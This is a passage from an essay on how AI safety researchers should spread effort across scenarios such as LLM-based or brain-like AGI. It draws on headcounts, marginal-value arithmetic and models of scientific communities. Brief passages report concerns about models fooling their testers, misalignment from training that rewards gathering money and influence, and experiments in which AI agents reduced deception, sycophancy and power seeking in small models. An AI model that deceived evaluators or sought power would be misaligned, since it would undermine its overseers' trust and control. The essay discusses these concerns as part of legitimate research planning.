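| Steeper (each doubling halves what is left to gain) | 536 | 320 | 143 |

So the 5% scenario should get anywhere from 0 to 143 people, depending on a curve that nobody has measured. The logarithm is a reasonable middle guess, but it breaks down when no one is working on a scenario. Its slope there is infinite, which would make any empty scenario infinitely urgent, however unlikely. In practice, the first person may achieve very little without colleagues to catch their mistakes. The formula is more believable once a scenario has at least a handful of people.

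### Ninety people and four

Most researchers can't reassign a field and only get to decide where they go themselves. Suppose that exactly one of two scenarios, A and B, is true, and that progress would be equally valuable in either. Ninety people work on A and four on B. If B has probability p and returns are logarithmic, one more person adds about p/4 on B and (1 − p)/90 on A. These are equal when

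p = 4/94 ≈ 4.3%.

Above that, the next person does more good on B. (The slope treats a person as a very small addition. If you work out the effect of adding a whole person, the threshold is 4.7%.)

Someone who gives B a 10% chance compares 0.10/4 = 0.025 for B with 0.90/90 = 0.010 for A. They should consider moving to B, even though they think A is nine times as likely, unless they're much better suited to A. Someone who gives B 3% compares 0.0075 with 0.0108 and should stay on A. At 3%, the best division of the 94 people puts 2.8 of them on B, so this person would still approve of the first three people on B but think the fourth would do slightly more good on A.

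The reason for moving disappears quickly as people act on it. If all 94 people give B a 10% chance, the ideal number working on B is between nine and ten, so about five should move. If all 90 people on the likelier scenario did the same calculation and moved at once, nobody would be left working on it. Agent-based models of scientific communities can explore this kind of coordination.

The threshold also depends on how valuable progress is in each scenario. If progress is worth twice as much in B, the threshold falls to about 2.2%. But estimates of leverage often account for neglect already, as Greenblatt's argument for early arrival does. Dividing such an estimate by the headcount counts the same neglect twice.

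It also matters how much of the work on A would help if B turned out to be true. Suppose a tenth of it would, and nothing carries over the other way. B then has the equivalent of 4 + 9 = 13 people, and the threshold becomes

p = (4 + 0.1 × 90) / 94 ≈ 13.8%.

The researcher at 10% should now stay on A. Even a little transfer can make a scenario much less neglected than it looks.

### Why a research portfolio is not a share portfolio

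People often defend work on unlikely scenarios by comparing the field to a sensible investor, who holds many different shares. The comparison is misleading, because investors diversify mainly to reduce variance. If two companies each have an expected return of 7%, buying both still gives an expected return of 7%, but a terrible year becomes less likely. An investor who didn't mind terrible years could simply buy the share with the highest expected return. (Economists often explain the dislike of variance by diminishing returns as well, since a second million improves your life less than the first. But that concerns what money is worth to its owner, whereas the curves above concern how much progress extra people make.)

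Researchers trying to reduce a single shared risk have no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in exchange for lower variance. Suppose one programme is certain to cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and another has an even chance of cutting it by 10 points or by nothing. The overall chance of catastrophe is the same with either. The reason to spread researchers across scenarios is that one more person adds little to a scenario many already work on.

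Within a scenario, there's another reason to spread out, which is that different approaches may fail independently. Suppose 100 people could work on either of two approaches, and each approach has a 50% chance of being a dead end. If it isn't, x people find a solution with probability 1 − e^(−x/50). Putting everyone on one approach gives

0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 43%.

With fifty people on each, each approach succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.316, so the chance that at least one does is

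1 − (1 − 0.316)² ≈ 53%.

The extra 10 points depend on the two approaches being dead ends for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that both are dead ends unless an AI's written reasoning is an honest account of what it's doing. If it is honest, the 100 people have the same 86% chance of finding a solution however they divide themselves, so the total is back to 43% and splitting up adds nothing. In an intermediate case, with a 40% chance that both approaches can work, a 40% chance that neither can and a 20% chance that only one can, splitting up gives about 47%.

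Researchers may therefore want to ask what would make all of a field's approaches fail together. With a dozen methods for overseeing LLMs, some might work where others fail if AGI is an LLM, but all of them might be useless if it's brain-like.

### Where the people are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time, or the equivalent, on technical AI safety, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same author's estimates were 300 and 100. Adding up the active technical organisations on the list by research area gives:

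| Research area | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of what models can and will do | 100 | 17% |
| LLM safety | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | 11 | 2% |
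| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) | 8 | 1% |
| Brain-like AGI | 1 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 40 | 7% |

Byrnes is the only person working on brain-like AGI. With 603 people working on other scenarios, the simple formula gives a threshold of 1/604, or less than 0.2%, so almost anyone who takes the scenario seriously should consider joining him. But if a tenth of everyone else's work would carry over to brain-like AGI, the threshold rises to about 10%. A researcher who gives the scenario a 5% chance could therefore reasonably decide either way, depending on how much of that work they think would carry over.

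These are counts of research areas, and the same area can serve several scenarios. A good method for reading a model's intentions might help whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. The figures are also rough, because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Each organisation gets only one category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists separate Anthropic teams for control, evaluations and other work. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years rose each time the author revised them, and suggested that the true current number might be 1.5 to 2 times as large.

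The count depends heavily on who is included. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves as people want. That's nearly as many as the other list gives for all of technical safety. Most of them work on teams that turn a raw model into a product, and they'd probably do much of this work even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Their motives don't matter when you're choosing a scenario, though. If their work would help in a scenario, then more people are already working on that scenario than a list of safety organisations suggests.

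The numbers also go out of date quickly. Technical safety has been growing by about 21% a year, which doubles it in under four years. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that in late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others. That's over twice as many people as the 2025 list gives for the whole company, though many of them won't be doing alignment research. Someone considering an unpopular scenario can get a more accurate count than any of these lists by writing down the names of the people working on it and asking them who's missing. They should also ask who is likely to join before the work is needed, since a project that looks neglected now may be crowded by 2035.

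### Why nobody is there

A scenario that few people work on may be an opportunity, or people may have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. AE Studio, a company that searches for overlooked alignment ideas, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, it recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and promised a $40 donation for each eligible response. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the field on a five-point scale, then predicted how the community as a whole would respond. About 18% helped to run an alignment organisation, but most were under 30 and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

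These researchers generally didn't think current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theory. AE Studio concluded neglected approaches deserved more effort, and suspected people preferred the popular areas because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. Brain-like AGI came up in the written answers as a neglected topic where promising newcomers could do a lot of good.

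The results are more than two years old, and they were never strong support for that conclusion. Pessimism about current work doesn't show that untested approaches will succeed. AE Studio expected its own ideas to fall under theory, which the respondents considered the least promising area, and the respondents may have been right. AE Studio answers that the ratings show only what one set of researchers thinks. That's fair, but the pessimism about current work came from the same people, so it's odd to rely on that and dismiss their ratings. They weren't in despair either, since they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be.

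You can put low promise into the 90-and-4 calculation. At 10%, moving to B was 2.5 times as good as staying on A. If a newcomer to B would make less than 40% as much progress as the formula assumes, moving is worse than staying. So it's worth finding out why the others stayed away. If several good people tried and got nowhere, that's a reason to expect less progress. If they left because nobody would fund them, that's much weaker evidence. And if most people avoid B because they think it's unlikely, you should already have allowed for that when you set your own credence, so you shouldn't mark B down again.

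Neglected approaches are also different from neglected scenarios. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, a catalogue entry on AE Studio's research, estimates that 15 people work on it and gives its target as the "average case", so a researcher could join this work without planning for an unlikely scenario. AE Studio builds prototypes of overlooked ideas, sometimes for theorists who need engineers, and looks especially for methods that make AI both safer and more capable. One project tries to make AI agents more honest by making their representations of themselves more like their representations of others. AI companies would profit from methods like these, so it would be slightly surprising if good ones were going unused.

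### One company's portfolio

An organisation can also cover several scenarios by choosing work that is useful in all of them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes such a plan, with scenarios that differ in how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

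Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, for much the same reason that Garfinkel advises planning for the tightrope. It wanted better ways to make AI safe and to tell how safe an AI is. If the techniques kept failing, that would suggest the problem might be insoluble, and Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to stop. Interpretability was especially important because a model that passes very hard tests might be safe or might be fooling its testers, so the best and worst scenarios could look the same until very late.

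It is useful to have one project that helps in several scenarios, but the 2023 plan gave no probabilities or staff numbers, so outsiders couldn't check whether the effort spent on each scenario matched how likely the scenario was. The whole plan also depended on Anthropic building some of the most capable models in order to study them. In the pessimistic scenarios, building such models is itself the dangerous activity, and the portfolio only works there if the evidence arrives before the disaster.

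Anthropic's current thinking is spread over several documents. In December 2025, Arb Research listed "an old vague view", presumably the 2023 statement, alongside newer material on the company's research directions. A month earlier, Hubinger had returned to the range of difficulties in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from his memo to Anthropic colleagues. He uses a scale by another Anthropic researcher, Chris Olah, on which alignment might be trivial, or about as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the Moon or solving one of the great open problems in computer science.

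Hubinger thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, but that this was little evidence against Moon-landing difficulty. The hardest problems hadn't come up yet, because people could still check a model's work by reading it and companies had done little training on long tasks that reward an AI for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from such training at 20–25%, and it was still his biggest worry. He had cut his estimate for misalignment arising from the earliest stage of training from 5–10% to 1–5%, since models had grown much larger without it appearing. The 2023 portfolio lacked estimates like these, though they are one employee's view.

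Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* instead groups the company's goals by kind of protection: security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Most goals have a deadline. On 19 October 2026, the company retired its alignment goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. It had been checking samples of training data against the published principles for its models' behaviour, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also set a goal to publish, by mid-January 2027, a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. This framework would be most valuable if alignment turns out to be very hard.

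Anthropic hasn't entirely dropped the pessimistic scenario. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism rather than arguing for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. Most of the work that Anthropic's reassigned staff are joining is useful only if careful engineering can succeed. Monitoring might also show that it can't, but the public roadmap doesn't show how many people are assigned to find out whether the company should stop.

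## What models of scientific communities show about spreading effort

The division of effort in AI safety results from many uncoordinated career choices. The same is true of other sciences, and philosophers have long disagreed about how scientists should divide their effort. Thomas Kuhn thought a mature science makes progress when nearly everyone works within a single framework, whereas Imre Lakatos wanted rival research programmes to compete all the time. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, treats these as the two extreme answers. Since 1990, philosophers have built mathematical models and simulations to find out when each is right. These models provide the most precise arguments for epistemic pluralism, and they also show when those arguments fail.

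### A community of truth-seekers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that swaps the two numbers. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, they all switch theories when they hear the result, although the two theories are still almost equally likely.

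Kitcher's other example is a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so everybody uses X-rays, and they're still working on it today. (Kitcher had DNA in mind. Watson and Crick found its structure by building models, though they relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data.)

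In the model, a method with n people working on it has a probability p(n) of finding the answer. If N people divide themselves between two methods, the community does best by maximising

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − P(both methods succeed).

The last term is there because finding the same structure twice is no better than finding it once. Kitcher considers two kinds of success function. In one, each extra person adds less than the person before:

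p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k says how quickly extra people bring it close to that limit. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) illustrates the problem with two theories that can't both be right, one with a 70% chance and one with a 30% chance. With 100 researchers and k = 0.05, the results are:

| How people choose | On the 70% theory | On the 30% theory | Chance that someone finds the answer |
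|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier theory | 100 | 0 | 70% |
| Everyone competes for a prize | 77 | 23 | 89% |
| Best possible division | 58 | 42 | 92% |

If everyone picks the more likely theory, the community has at least a 30% chance of failing, however hard people work. In the best division, 42 of the 100 people work on a theory that all of them consider probably wrong. This model fits the choice between AI scenarios quite well, since preparing for a scenario helps only if that scenario happens.

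Kitcher's other success function is S-shaped:

p(n) = p × (3x² − 2x³),

where x is the number of people on the method divided by the number it needs to reach its full potential. The first few people now achieve very little. Suppose each theory needs 100 people and the community has exactly 100. Putting everyone on the likelier theory gives a 70% chance of success, while splitting them equally gives only 50%. A community of 200 could staff both theories fully. Pluralism therefore suits large fields better than small ones.

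### Letting credit do the work

In the middle row of the table, researchers care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Kitcher compares each theory to a lottery in which everyone working on it holds one ticket. If all 100 people work on the likelier theory, each has about a 0.7% chance of the prize. The first person to switch to the other theory would have about a 1.5% chance. People keep switching until the chances are roughly equal, with 77 people on the likelier theory and 23 on the other. Selfish researchers serve the community much better than truth-seekers do in this example, though too few of them still work on the less likely theory.

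Michael Strevens developed the argument in 2003 to explain the priority rule, by which the first scientist to make a discovery gets all the credit. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes two of the reward schemes he compared. In one, which he calls Marge, scientists are rewarded in proportion to how much they raise their project's chance of success. Strevens assumes diminishing returns but doesn't specify a formula. With the numbers above, the hundredth person on the 70% theory adds about 0.024 percentage points, while the first person on the 30% theory adds 1.46, so under Marge that person earns 60 times the reward by switching. People stop switching when 58 are on the 70% theory and 42 are on the 30% theory, which is the best possible division.

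The other scheme is the priority rule, under which a scientist gets nothing for coming second. Scientists therefore want a project that is likely to succeed but has few rivals. Strevens argues that these two motives together bring the community close to the best division of effort, and that this is why the rule is acceptable in science even though it seems so harsh on the runner-up.

Credit doesn't always work this well. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) imagine three researchers deciding whether to leave their ordinary work and race to decode some Stone Age symbols. Alice is the strongest, then Bob, then Carol. The prize is big enough to make entering worthwhile for two of them, but not for all three. If Alice and Bob are in the race, Carol does better to stay out. If Alice and Carol are in it, Bob does better to stay out, even though Alice and Bob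 would finish sooner on average. In either case, nobody gains by changing their choice. Bergstrom and his colleagues also find that publishing partial results can delay the full solution, because some people who would have stayed to the end if only the full solution earned credit leave after the easy stages.

In AI safety, the desire for credit probably steers people away from neglected work. If AGI never turns out to be brain-like, nobody will learn whether Byrnes's ideas would have worked. If it is brain-like and nothing goes wrong, people may never know that he was the reason. A paper on today's LLMs, by contrast, can bring citations and a job offer within a year. In Strevens's model, ambition leads researchers into neglected areas, but there's little reason to expect that in AI safety.

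Kitcher also considered scientists who choose whatever work is best for the community, but he doubted that people are so altruistic. Quite a few people in AI safety do try to choose their work this way. They can calculate how neglected a scenario is to help them choose, but to get this right they need to know what everyone else is working on.

### What researchers can see

Kitcher and Strevens both assume that every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on that number. When Muldoon and Weisberg relaxed either assumption, too many scientists ended up on the wrong project.

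They tested the first assumption by scattering 500 simulated scientists over a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges join up. Distance on the grid represents how hard it is for two scientists to communicate, and each scientist can see only the choices of people within a certain radius. The scientists choose between two projects with equal rewards and equal potential, but the harder one needs more people. When everyone can see everyone else, most choose the harder project. With a radius of 12, which covers a little over a third of the grid, most choose the easier one. With a radius below 7, which covers about an eighth of the grid or less, nobody works on the harder project.

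This happens because scientists in the model treat the few colleagues they see as the whole field, and in a small field everyone should work on the easier project. A real researcher who knew they were seeing an eighth of the field could multiply by eight, but the people they know probably do similar work to their own, so the estimate could still be badly wrong. Rough head counts like those in the previous section are better than judging from the colleagues one knows.

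Scientists also disagree about the chances of success, which may help spread their effort. Viola cites a reply to Kitcher by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who pointed out that people with different estimates will work on different projects even if each wants only to work on the likeliest one. But they might also all agree on the wrong one. Goldman's point complicates the earlier advice to move your credence towards your peers'. If half a field gives a scenario 5% and half gives it 70%, and everyone works on what they find likeliest, the half at 70% will prepare for it. If they all move to 37% and give a rival scenario 63%, nobody will prepare for the first scenario.

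Viola also stresses that changing methods takes a scientist time and effort, so a field can adjust its balance more easily through training and hiring. In AI safety, the number of technical staff has been growing by about 21% a year. If all the newcomers joined one neglected area, it would have over a sixth of the field's technical staff after a year, even if no established researchers moved.

### Followers and mavericks

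Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, model research as exploring a hilly landscape. Each place represents an approach to a topic, made up of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Scientists start on low ground and learn how high a place is by going there.

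Lone workers ignore everyone else. They take a step and keep going if the ground rises. If it falls, they turn back and try a random direction. On level ground they mostly stay put, but have a 2% chance of setting off in a random direction. Followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them. Communities of only followers did worse than communities of lone workers, and communities of only mavericks did far better than either. In mixed communities, the mavericks helped the followers make more progress.

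Later work weakened the case for mavericks. In 2015, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued that some of the original study's conclusions resulted from errors, and that deliberately looking for untried approaches need not be the best way to search. They also found reasons to doubt that learning from others helps much when the landscape is complicated. Also in 2015, Johanna Thoma objected that the scientists in the original model could move only to neighbouring approaches. When she let them move more freely, a mixture of explorers and followers did better than a community of one type, provided they were flexible enough and knew enough about each other's work. Thoma's version seems closer to how research works, but the disagreement makes these models a poor basis for deciding how many mavericks a field needs.

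All these simulations also depend on immediate feedback, which AI scenarios lack. A simulated scientist who reaches high ground knows it at once, and others can follow. Someone who works on the safety of brain-like AGI may not find out how important the work is until somebody builds such a system. A maverick in AI safety therefore can't count on success to attract followers, and has to persuade people in advance.

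Most models also treat the list of theories as fixed, although somebody has to think of new ones. *A Unified Model* lets its scientists invent theories. If A people are working on a theory and they and their predecessors have made P contributions to it, the value of one more contribution is

(A + 1)^α / (P + 1),

where α measures how much people gain from working on the same thing. A brand-new theory has a value of 1. If α is 1 and 99 people have each made one contribution, the old theory also has a value of 1. After five contributions each, its value is about 0.2, so inventing something new is five times as attractive. The simulated community goes through cycles in which a theory becomes popular, runs out of easy contributions and gives way to another. Scenario work could follow the same pattern, but only if researchers notice that they're running out of good projects, and the steady arrival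 of new LLMs to study may prevent that.

### Settling too early

For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) recount how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out the rival theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Research on the bacterial theory almost stopped, but a few people persisted, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right.

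Kevin Zollman simulated this kind of mistake, and *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) summarises the results. In his model, scientists try to work out which of two hypotheses is true, using noisy experiments of their own and of the colleagues they're in contact with. Over 10,000 runs of each arrangement, scientists in a ring, where each hears only from two neighbours, reached the truth more often than scientists who all heard from one another. But when fully connected communities of ten did reach the truth, they got there about five times faster.

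Less communication can help because an unlucky result then misleads fewer scientists. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has about a one-in-six chance of curing four or fewer. If all ten scientists hear about such a trial, they may all give up on the treatment, and then nobody runs the trials that would correct the mistake. In a ring, only the unlucky scientist and two neighbours hear about it, and the other seven carry on. The diversity only needs to last until the evidence is strong enough that the community is unlikely to settle on the wrong answer.

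This argument supports variety in safety methods better than variety in AI scenarios. If everyone abandons a promising way of detecting deception after one bad experiment, they stop getting evidence about it. But AI companies keep producing evidence about whether LLMs will lead to AGI, whether or not anyone studies the safety of the alternatives. The main reason to keep people on an unlikely scenario is to be prepared for it, as in Kitcher's model. Speed also matters more in AI safety than it did in ulcer research. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a community that takes five times as long to reach the right answer may reach it too late.

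In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks defended a more general claim, the Independence Thesis, which says that a rule of inquiry can be good for an individual but bad for a group, or the reverse. For example, someone who works alone and only ever tests their favourite theory may never discover the right one if their favourite is wrong. But a group of such people with different favourites will test every theory, and can find the right one if they eventually listen to each other's results. A group of more reasonable people who all weigh the evidence in the same way may all drop a good theory at the same time.

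So a researcher can sensibly have one credence for betting and use a different rule to choose projects. A doctor has to settle on one treatment for her patient, but a field has hundreds of people to place. If each researcher followed their independent impression when choosing work, the field would spread out without anyone having to count heads. But it would spread out according to people's opinions. A scenario that everyone thinks has a 10% chance would still get nobody, however much good the first few people could do, unless some of them chose it for its neglect. (Whether people who doubt a scenario can do good work on it is a separate question.)

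### AI safety as a research community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how ideas form and spread in the field through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. All of these can carry the same assumptions to newcomers. Someone might choose a career after advice from an organisation in the community, take a forecast from one of its forums, and then enter a competition that rewards work based on that forecast. The community looks more like Zollman's fully connected network than his ring.

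Ahmed and colleagues concentrate on this one community and don't examine parallel ones in depth, such as researchers who focus on the harms of existing AI, so their study can't show that AI safety is more uniform than other fields. Describing how an assumption spreads also doesn't show that it's false. People on the forums also disagree openly a good deal. Byrnes, for example, objects to the focus on LLMs.

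In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs stricter standards of evidence than mainstream AI research, including independent checks of its main claims. Navaie also reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. All four papers on adversarial testing or robustness reported how systems behave in bad cases, but none of the six on interpretability or on training models with human feedback did.

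Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie coded them alone. The result is compatible with a true replication rate of up to 28%, and a larger study is under way. But if replication is rare, settling on a theory early is more dangerous. The scientists in Zollman's model keep producing new data on the theories they pursue, which may outweigh a misleading result. A field that shares results quickly but seldom repeats them has the same disadvantage as the connected network, with less chance of correcting the error.

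### Whether cheap AI labour makes research more alike

Byrnes's scenario has one person working on it, partly because a research career is expensive. AI agents could research scenarios like it for very little money. But if everyone consults the same few AI models, they may all end up doing the same research.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates the second possibility. In its main setting, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do their work, and the value of each decision depends on nine others. AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the rest, such as how to run a patient study. In each round, a team copies its most successful contact, tries changing a decision within its own expertise, or asks the AI. The basic AI tells every team to copy the data-related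 decisions of whichever team is doing best.

On average, this advice reduced the diversity of the teams' methods by 25%. Moderate use of AI still improved the final results when the ten decisions it could advise on were largely separate from the others. When the two groups of decisions depended heavily on each other, the advice helped little, and heavy use made the results worse. Teams with broad expertise of their own often did better with AI at first but worse in the end, because they had copied an early leader and stopped exploring.

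Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Having the AI pick a team at random from the top tenth helped only when the decisions were largely separate. Tailoring the advice to each team's other decisions helped in many more cases, and with light use it kept diversity about the same or raised it slightly. The tailored advice always identified the single change that would help a team most. A version that made some mistakes did only slightly worse, but real AI models may lack information about a team's other decisions.

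Choosing methods for an AI scenario seems to involve decisions that depend heavily on each other. For example, monitoring an AI's written reasoning may work very well if advanced AI reasons in words and be useless if it doesn't. Advice based on what works best for most safety researchers could therefore mislead someone preparing for a different kind of AI.

AI agents that do research have shown some of the same tendencies. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of five Claude agents tried to fix ten common failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it out and read the other agents' results. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on larger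 models and on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in price is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150. At those rates, 2,000 hours of work costs $8,000 instead of $300,000, not counting the computing power for experiments.

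The agents' ideas were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a well-known earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. The breadth of the agents' ideas was unrelated to how well they did, so this similarity didn't obviously hold them back. Requiring more novel methods gave mixed results. In a wider behavioural test, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

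An earlier Anthropic experiment found a clearer benefit from variety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Left to choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. When each started with a different direction, they kept exploring, improved faster and finished with a better result. In the August study, by contrast, giving five agents different human ideas to start from made no difference, perhaps because they were fixing well-studied problems, where the standard approach is already a good starting point.

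If AI agents think too much alike, a sentence in their instructions can send them in different directions, which is much easier than persuading nine people to change careers. Agents also don't need credit for being first or have to worry about finding a job afterwards. This helps a lot with a scenario that has been neglected for lack of people, provided somebody assigns agents to it.

But agents do best when they can measure their progress. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method on a real model in about half an hour. Nobody has a brain-like AGI to test, and they acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. Automated labour will therefore tend to go to problems in today's LLMs, where many people are already working.

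This could make human work on the neglected scenarios more valuable. In the earlier example with 90 people on one scenario and four on another, suppose agents add the equivalent of 900 people to the first and nobody to the second. The next person should then choose the second scenario if its probability is above about 0.4%, instead of 4.3%. But this assumes that the agents don't need more people to direct them. If each person on the crowded scenario directs the equivalent of ten extra people, and a newcomer to it would do the same, the effects cancel out and the threshold stays at 4.3%. Whether AI progress is a reason to move to a neglected scenario therefore depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

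Agents might also help decide which projects deserve support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident after discussing their disagreements, the best model in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

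Such unreliable human judgement is bad for any particular proposal, but it spreads money across more projects. Ten funders who consult ten different experts will probably support a mix of projects, including a few that most experts dislike. If they all follow the same model's ranking, they'll support the same projects and make the same mistakes. The field could therefore end up worse off even if the model was better than any single expert.

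DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, warns that people who rank projects one at a time can miss a mistaken assumption that all the projects share. The paper recommends reserving some capacity for work that could expose such a mistake. It also suggests using several AI models that start from different assumptions, though models with similar training data may share blind spots.

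Setting aside capacity needn't cost much. An organisation that spends $1 million a year on agents at $4 an hour gets 250,000 hours of work. Reserving 5% of those hours for brain-like AGI would provide 12,500 hours, about as many as six full-time people work in a year. Somebody would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, which would be a lot of work for Byrnes alone.

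## Whether to do the work yourself or leave it to those who believe in it

Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers ought to have fifty people preparing for brain-like AGI. Only one in twenty of the possible groups of fifty includes you, so the field's need doesn't by itself give you a particular reason to join. Whether you should switch depends on how much you'd achieve compared with the other people who might switch, and on what would happen to your current work if you left it.

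### A sceptic and a believer

Economists say someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than other people would. A person can be the best at a job and still lack a comparative advantage in it, because they're needed more elsewhere.

Imagine two researchers, Nora and Tom. Nora gives brain-like AGI a 10% chance and Tom gives it 60%, and both think AGI will otherwise be an LLM. The table shows how many units of useful progress each could make in a year if the scenario they prepared for came true.

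| | On LLMs | On brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nora (the sceptic) | 10 | 6 |
| Tom (the believer) | 4 | 5 |

To keep things simple, suppose a second person on either scenario would only repeat what the first had done, so they should take one each. By Nora's probabilities, the two arrangements are worth

- Nora on LLMs, Tom on brain-like AGI: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5,
- Tom on LLMs, Nora on brain-like AGI: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2.

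By Tom's probabilities, they're worth 7 and 5.2. Nora would do better work on brain-like AGI than Tom, but they should both want her to stay out of it. They don't have to agree on the probability, because swapping places would make sense only if the chance of brain-like AGI were above about 86%.

Now change Tom's skills. He's as good as Nora on LLMs, but the work on brain-like AGI requires a knowledge of neuroscience that only Nora has, and he would achieve nothing there. By Nora's probabilities, the arrangements are now worth

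- Nora on LLMs, Tom on brain-like AGI: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,
- Tom on LLMs, Nora on brain-like AGI: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

So the sceptic should work on brain-like AGI, and the person who believes in it should work on LLMs.

The margin is small, though. If Tom could make only 9 units of progress on LLMs, the second arrangement would be worth 8.7 and Nora should stay where she is. At these odds, being the only person with the right skill isn't enough unless somebody can do your old job almost as well. Such a replacement is easier to find in a crowded area than in a small one. A weaker replacement would be enough if the new work had higher leverage. If each unit of progress on brain-like AGI did five times as much good as a unit on LLMs, Nora should switch as long as Tom could make at least about 6.7 units of progress on LLMs.

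It also matters who would do the work if you didn't. Suppose a funder has money for one post on brain-like AGI, and Nora would make 6 units of progress in it. If the next in line is a believer who would make 5, Nora adds only 1 unit by taking the post. If it would otherwise stay empty, she adds 6. She can easily find out which is the case by asking the funder who else has applied.

### Sorting by belief or filling gaps

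A field could let people work on whatever scenario they find most likely. The advantages are that nobody needs to coordinate or count how many people are working on each scenario, and that people tend to know more about possibilities they take seriously.

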